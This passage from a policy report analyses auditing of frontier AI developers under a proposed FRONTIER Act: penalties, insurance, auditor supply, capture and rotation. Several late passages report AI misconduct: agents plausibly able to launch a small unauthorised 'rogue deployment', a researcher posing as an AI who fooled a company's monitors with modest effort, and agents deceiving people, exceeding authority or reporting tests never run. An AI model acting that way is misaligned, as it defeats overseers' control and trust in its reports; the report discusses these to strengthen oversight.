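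Penalties for a failed back-check work much better because they don't depend on a disaster. The table assumes that back-checks repeat one audit in five and catch every wrong pass, that the verifier's annual fee is $5 million, and that each of its three clients is worth $30 million in future fees.

| Consequence of a wrong pass | Yearly chance | Cost to the verifier | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
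| Damages after a catastrophe | 0.5% | $30 million | $150,000 |
| Repayment of the year's fee | 20% | $5 million | $1 million |
| Fine of five times the fee, as in South Korea | 20% | $25 million | $5 million |
| Loss of licence | 20% | $90 million | $18 million |

When developers choose their verifiers, an honest fail puts $15 million of the verifier's fees at risk, and only the loss of its licence outweighs that. Officials may hesitate to revoke a licence when there are few verifiers. If assigning verifiers to developers cuts q to 0.05, an honest fail puts only $1.5 million of fees at risk. The fine would then outweigh that risk, and repaying the fee would nearly do so.

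If an auditor has to repay its fee after a wrong pass, the amount is known in advance, no court has to estimate the damage, and even a small firm can afford it. The money should go to the scheme, because refunding the developer would reward it for choosing a lenient auditor.

### Caps, compulsory cover and signatures

Capping liability is a compromise between section 5(q) and unlimited damages. Germany caps an auditor's liability for a negligent audit of a listed company at €16 million, with no cap for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. Lawmakers raised the cap from €4 million after the collapse of the payments company Wirecard, whose auditor had approved false accounts for years. A cap makes the risk insurable and reduces the small verifier's price advantage, but a cap below what the verifier can pay also reduces the deterrent.

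A cap works best with compulsory insurance, since otherwise a verifier might be unable to pay even the capped amount. EU law requires certifiers of medical devices to carry liability insurance unless the state accepts the liability. Suppose AI verifiers had to carry $500 million of cover. Using the earlier probabilities, the fair premium for an honest verifier would be $1 million a year per client, which is a fifth of its fee. The policy would cover a tenth of a $5 billion loss.

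Developers would pay that premium through higher audit fees. If the only aim is more money for victims, increasing the developers' own retention would be simpler. Compulsory cover is more useful for its effect on the verifier, because the insurer would want to know how the audits are done. The policy should leave the verifier to pay the first few million dollars of any claim, and the premium should rise after a failed back-check.

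Liability policies normally exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but section 5(q) permits claims only for wilful misconduct. An injured person who met its very demanding standard of proof might therefore find that the insurer owed nothing and that only the verifier's own assets were available to pay the claim. A compulsory policy should have to pay the victim even when the verifier lied, and let the insurer recover the money from the verifier afterwards.

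Another possibility is to hold individuals responsible. The lead assessor who signs a verifier's report faces no personal penalty under section 5 of the FRONTIER Act if the report is false. Section 5(q) mentions only the organization, so it is unclear whether the immunity would also cover its employees.

Evidence from accounting suggests that requiring auditors to sign in their own names has a modest effect. After Britain began requiring this of lead audit partners in 2009, Carcello and Li found higher audit fees and fewer signs of manipulated profits. A later study by Cunningham and colleagues found little change after American audit firms had to start naming their partners. An assessor who could be banned from all AI audits for five years would have a stronger reason to be careful. The ban would also still apply if the assessor changed employers, whereas a small verifier that owes damages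 can close and reopen under another name.

These penalties are harder to apply when the state does the audit. The US government allows lawsuits over its employees' negligence but makes an exception for decisions that involve policy judgment. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from an oral vaccine sued over the government's approval of the vaccine. The Supreme Court let the case continue because officials have no discretion to approve a vaccine without the test data the regulations require. By the same reasoning, a government evaluator who skipped a compulsory test might expose the state to a lawsuit, while one who misjudged whether a model's benefits outweighed its risks probably would not.

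## Too few qualified auditors: the AI evaluation industry and the risk of capture

Losing its licence is the most expensive penalty for an auditor that wrongly passes a developer, but a government can revoke a licence only if other auditors can take over the work. Few organizations could audit a frontier developer today, and most of them need something from the developers. This raises the risk of capture, in which an auditor comes to serve the interests of the companies it is meant to check.

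### Who could do the work today

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. They put METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. Britain's AISI had more than 100 technical staff.

METR's website now lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each of three main lines of work in 2026. By August 2026, METR had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so money is probably no longer its main constraint.

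Apollo has changed more. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving the nonprofit sector to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Venture investors paid for a new product team. According to *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026), the company now offers Watcher, software that monitors coding agents. Its research on scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing goals of their own) has shifted towards predicting how future models will behave, and evaluations are now the "second priority".

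Many specialists are not free to do eligibility audits because they have other research to do. AISI's staff work for the British government, which may not want to lend them to an American insurance scheme. Accounting and security-testing firms have far more people, who could review governance and ordinary computer security, but most would need specialists' help to judge whether a model is hiding what it can do.

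### Free tokens and invited guests

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction. But it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for the use of their models. If an evaluator spent $15 million a year and also received $3 million of free model use, the companies would be supplying a sixth of its resources. A public scheme could remove this dependence by using the levy to buy the tokens.

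Access to the models is harder to replace. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company as inviting outside experts to test its models, and a company can stop inviting an expert it finds troublesome.

Evaluators that depend on invitations have still published awkward findings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a joint assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) says the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR also stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. However, all four companies had volunteered to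 take part, and none stood to lose public insurance because of the findings.

METR's independence could also keep it out of a market in which developers hire verifiers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that METR had not taken payment from frontier laboratories for running evaluations. If it keeps to that policy, METR, one of the most experienced evaluators, could serve as a verifier under a law like the FRONTIER Act only by working for free. A common fund might be able to pay it.

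Small evaluators must also protect the confidential information they see. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for accessing public models. It believes the attackers did not access any sensitive information. An evaluator with 30 employees needs much the same defences as one with 300, which favours large firms.

### How many auditors would a scheme need?

Suppose six developers each need two audits a year, and each audit takes 15 people ten weeks. The scheme would then need 1,800 person-weeks a year, or about 39 full-time auditors working 46 weeks each.

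Judging by recent exercises, 150 person-weeks per audit seems a reasonable guess. METR and Redwood Research each lent one employee for three weeks to attack OpenAI's internal monitoring, a total of six person-weeks. In November Apollo Research reported on a pilot in which six evaluators spent four months studying training, evaluations and internal use at OpenAI. If they worked full-time, that was roughly 100 person-weeks, and an eligibility audit would also have to cover security and governance.

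Two audits a year may not be enough. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like July's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators need to work inside companies with the same access as employees. The table adds these embedded evaluators and the back-checks to the estimate.

| Work | Full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Two audits a year at each of six developers | 39 |
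| Back-checks repeating a fifth of the audit work | 8 |
| Six evaluators inside each developer all year | 41 |
| Total | 88 |

If auditors also spend a quarter of their time on training, research and administration, the total rises to about 117 people. This is probably near the upper end, because evaluators inside the companies could take over some of the audit work. That would still be a large share of the few hundred specialists, most of whom already have jobs they want to do.

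The fees should be high enough to attract people. At the $5 million per audit assumed earlier, 39 auditors would bring in $60 million a year, or about $1.5 million each. Some of that would go on computing and security, but much would remain for salaries. Barnes says METR has to compete with the laboratories for staff because it needs people who can follow their increasingly complicated safety arguments.

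Auditors' skill may matter more than their number. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes. A team of fifteen working from a checklist might have missed both the weakness and this way to fix it.

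The scheme needs about 35 people at a time if it spreads its audits evenly over the year, but 90 if all six developers need a report in the same ten weeks. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would create such a rush, because every existing very large developer would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first licence being granted to a verifier "with capacity to accept an engagement". Licensing one verifier with room for one client would start the one-year period for all of them. The companies that signed the White House pledges also share a hiring deadline, at the end of this month.

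### Income ceilings with six customers

Even a rule that no client may provide more than a quarter of a verifier's income would leave few verifiers in business. Ceilings in other fields are stricter, usually 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, according to Brundage and colleagues. A firm with six equal clients receives 16.7% of its income from each, so it would exceed both of these limits even if it audited every frontier developer in the scheme. A firm with fewer frontier clients would need a great deal of other work to stay within them.

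| Equal-sized frontier clients | Income needed from elsewhere, 15% ceiling | Income needed from elsewhere, 10% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 55% | 70% |
| 6 | 10% | 40% |

A verifier with three clients that each pay $10 million a year would need almost $37 million of other annual income to meet the 15% ceiling. It might earn this by selling software or advice, perhaps to the developers' customers or suppliers, which could create new conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold. Under EU law, a financial auditor that gets more than 15% of its income from one client for three years in a row must discuss safeguards with that client's audit committee, but doesn't have to resign at once.

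A large accounting firm would easily meet any of these ceilings, but that may not make it independent. Enron, which Brundage and colleagues cite as a warning about reliance on a few large clients, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting in 2000. The total was only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered far more to the Houston office and to the partners who looked after Enron. A ceiling for AI verifiers should therefore apply to the audit team, and to how the firm sets its leaders' pay.

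The ceiling matters much less if a common fund assigns the auditors, because no single developer could then take a firm's income away.

### Shares and future jobs

Auditors who still hold shares from earlier jobs at developers can have a strong reason to be lenient. A hypothetical auditor with $2 million of a developer's shares would lose $200,000 if a harsh report cut the share price by 10%, which for some auditors would be most of a year's salary.

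Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose any shares they hold in it. They accept this compromise because excluding every shareholder could leave too few experts. Anthropic's planned share sale should eventually make it easier for its former staff to sell their shares. Index funds are a smaller problem because an auditor whose fund holds hundreds of companies has little to gain from protecting one of them.

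Auditors may also be lenient because of where they used to work or where they hope to work next. A cooling-off period, which makes a person wait before moving from one role to the other, can address either concern, but the drawbacks differ.

Temporarily barring new recruits from auditing their former employers excludes few auditors. Suppose a field of 120 auditors hires 24 people a year from the six developers. A one-year ban would stop an average of four people from auditing each developer, and a two-year ban would stop eight, but they could all still audit the other five. Brundage and colleagues suggest that, where a long ban would exclude too many experts, recent employees could do narrow technical tasks for an audit that someone else leads.

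Restricting which jobs auditors can take next is more expensive. If auditors rotate among developers, a few years of work could bar someone from nearly the whole industry, and good candidates might refuse the job. The scheme could pay auditors during the ban. If 8 of the 39 auditors leave for developers each year and receive $400,000 each to wait a year, the cost is $3.2 million, about 5% of the audit bill. That looks worthwhile, since it makes auditors less dependent on a potential employer's goodwill without asking them to give up their careers.

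American law bars an audit firm from auditing a company that has hired a member of its audit team as a top financial executive, unless a year has passed since that person worked on the audit. The EU requires a lead auditor to wait two years before taking a senior post at a listed client. The FRONTIER Act's July text leaves income ceilings and any cooling-off periods to later regulations.

### Rotation when there are only four firms

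Financial auditors in Europe and South Korea can rotate because other firms can take their place. If four AI verifiers could each audit two developers, they could cover eight, two more than the scheme needs, so supply would look adequate.

Suppose only four firms, A, B, C and D, are qualified to audit a developer, and each must leave after three years and stay away for six. A has just finished its term, and B has a conflict of interest because it sells the developer monitoring software, so the scheme can choose only C or D. If it chooses C, D will be the only candidate three years later, because A still can't return and B still has its conflict. Three years after that, A will be the only candidate. From the seventh year onward, the developer always knows which firm is coming next.

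Shortening the time away to three years would always leave two candidates, if both had staff available. If D lost its licence, the remaining firms would have room for exactly six developers, and this developer would have only one candidate at each change. If that firm had a conflict of interest, the developer would have none. The regulator might then waive the conflict rule, bring back the outgoing firm early or treat D's offence as less serious.

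Letting a new firm enter would help more than shortening the time away. A scheme with few verifiers should also bar them from selling anything to any frontier developer, even one they aren't currently auditing. B's software contract made a quarter of the market unavailable to this developer before the draw began. A developer that wanted a particular auditor could deliberately give contracts to the others to disqualify them.

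### Arthur Andersen and the fear of losing another firm

Arthur Andersen was one of five accounting firms that audited most of the world's large companies. It had about 85,000 employees, 28,000 of them in the United States. After Enron collapsed, prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice by destroying documents. Clients left, and it stopped auditing public companies in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but little of the firm remained by then.

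GAO reported in 2003 that the remaining four firms audited more than 78% of US public companies, and that the companies they audited made 99% of all public companies' sales. A large multinational often had fewer than four real choices of auditor, for the same reasons that limited the choices of large companies in South Korea.

Two years later KPMG, one of the four, admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue a conviction if it paid $456 million and accepted outside monitoring. The attorney general acknowledged that convicting an organization can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. The fear of being left with three firms may not have decided the case, since KPMG had cooperated, but it gave the firm's lawyers a very strong argument.

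KPMG stood to lose less (L in the incentive condition) than the law on paper suggested. An AI verifier might expect the same, because if four firms each do a quarter of the audits and the regulator revokes one firm's licence, a quarter of the audits stop until someone takes them over.

Andersen's collapse also suggests how to make the threat of revoking a licence believable. Many of its partners and staff moved to rival firms, sometimes whole offices at a time, and took their clients with them. When an AI scheme revokes a licence, it could have a temporary manager run the firm's audits and let assessors who did nothing wrong join other verifiers. The owners and the assessors at fault would then lose their business without the scheme losing all of its expertise. Fines and bans on individuals, which leave the firm in place, would cover less serious cases.

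### Europe's shortage of device certifiers

The EU's 2017 rules on medical devices, adopted after the PIP scandal, required certifiers to apply for new approval and show that they had enough clinical and technical experts. About 80 certifiers worked under the old rules in the early 2010s, but only about 20 had approval when the new rules took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic.

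Manufacturers had until May 2024 to replace most of their old certificates. In January 2023 the European Commission reported that nearly 23,000 certificates were still valid under the old rules. By October 2022, certifiers had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 new certificates. They expected to issue a total of about 7,000 by the deadline, less than a third of the number needed. The EU postponed the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest.

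Manufacturers shared the blame with the certifiers, since many had applied late or sent incomplete documents. Europe was probably better off without some of the certifiers that disappeared. But the shortage meant that devices stayed on sale for years under certificates from the system that PIP had discredited. Supply recovered to around 50 approved certifiers by 2025, much more slowly than the original timetable allowed.

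If no auditor is available, a public reinsurer could face the same choice between refusing cover to a developer that may be safe and covering one that nobody has checked. The EU gave its extension only to manufacturers that applied by May 2024 and had a written agreement with a certifier by that September. An AI scheme could similarly offer temporary cover only to developers that applied on time, with a higher premium and a larger retention. Those terms would give developers a reason to help their auditors finish promptly.

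### An inspector for the auditors

The United States responded to Enron by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects audit firms under the SEC's supervision. A levy based mainly on listed companies' market value funds the PCAOB, whose budget was about $400 million in 2025. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. The PCAOB therefore raises p, the chance of discovering a wrong pass, but does little to q.

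The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The 2024 figure for the four largest firms was 20%. A deficiency means the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, though the accounts may still have been correct. Inspectors pick many of the riskiest audits, so the deficiency rate across all audits is probably lower.

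Some of the best evidence that inspections help comes from countries that refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls and allowed less manipulation of profits than auditors who were not. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but a 2020 study by Gipper, Leuz and Maffett used the staggered start of inspections within the United States and found that investors reacted more strongly to company profits after inspections began. This suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

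Inspection can also reduce the number of auditors without reducing quality. DeFond and Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the reforms. These firms had been worse than those that stayed, and their former clients moved to stricter auditors. But America had enough small firms to lose hundreds of them, while an AI scheme with four verifiers would have too few left if inspection drove out two.

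The PCAOB has suffered from staff moving to the firms they inspected. From 2015, KPMG hired former PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to review. It reworked some of the files before the inspectors arrived, and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. If an auditor knows which fifth of its audits inspectors will repeat, p is almost zero for the rest. AI back-checkers should therefore choose their sample as late as possible, and the scheme's cooling-off rules should cover them too.

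Political independence has been harder to secure. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and transfer its work to the SEC, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the measure didn't belong in a budget bill. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new PCAOB chairman. The PCAOB had its own income from a levy, but this didn't protect it from legislators who wanted to close it.

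Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the PCAOB. They suggest that several governments could appoint and remove its board members, to make capture by one government less likely. People from outside both AI and auditing would have significant representation. The body could pay more than a government agency, and would need to, because its inspectors would come from the same small group as the auditors. Ten inspectors would equal about a quarter of the 39 people needed for the audits.

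### Making a small supply go further

Subcontracting lets a lead auditor bring in specialists for one part of an audit. The FRONTIER Act's July text allows it and keeps the lead verifier responsible for the whole report. But subcontractors take on the verifier's obligations, so unless the regulations make an exception, the Act's conflict-of-interest rules could bar a developer's recent employees from the narrow technical role that Brundage and colleagues propose for them.

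Subcontracting can also hide a shortage of assessors. If four verifiers all send their biological testing to SecureBio, the market has only one biology assessor. If a second verifier then back-checked the first one's audit, the same people would repeat the biology section. The scheme should consider subcontractors when it decides whether two audits are independent.

Universities could supply more auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose short training and accreditation for academic researchers, including graduate students, who have many of the right skills and would benefit from the income. An academic whose laboratory depends on an AI company for grants or computing has much the same conflict of interest as a commercial auditor, so the disclosure rules would have to cover both.

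Phasing in the audits would give the pool of auditors time to grow. The same paper sorts audits into four levels of assurance. The first, roughly the best current practice, relies heavily on what the company provides, while the fourth would rule out significant deception by the company and isn't yet feasible. A scheme could begin with one basic audit a year for each developer, which would need about 20 staff under the earlier assumptions, and add a second when more auditors are available. The scheme should offer less public money at first. For example, a basic audit might qualify a developer for $5 billion of cover and a more thorough one for $25 billion (both figures are invented). Developers that wanted the larger amount would then have a reason to help auditors develop better methods.

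AI could do part of the work. In early 2026 METR found that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks when the results were easy to check, but did worse on tasks that needed strategic judgment. Agents are therefore better suited to running tests and searching logs than to deciding what a developer might be hiding. If AI did 40% of the work, the twelve audits would need 23 people instead of 39.

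METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the job or appear to have finished it. An agent might report a test it never ran, so a person would have to check a sample of its work. Most of the best models belong to the companies under audit. Auditing a developer with its own model is unwise, and a competitor's model isn't neutral either. Running the same check with models from two companies, and having a person examine the disagreements, would reduce both problems.

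The FRONTIER Act's July text would at least give Congress warning of a shortage, by requiring GAO to report every year on the number of licensed verifiers, their capacity, their independence from the AI industry and barriers to entry. If the bill became law in January 2027 and the first suitable licence were issued that October, GAO's first report would be due in January 2028 and developers would need verifiers by October 2028. Congress would have only nine months to act on the report. The bill should also let the Under Secretary stagger the developers' starting dates if GAO finds too little capacity.

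The number of licences alone could overstate how many verifiers are available to each developer. In the rotation example there were four verifiers, but one developer had only one available from the seventh year. GAO could report how many verifiers each developer has left after excluding those with conflicts, those that have just finished a term and those that rely on the same subcontractors.
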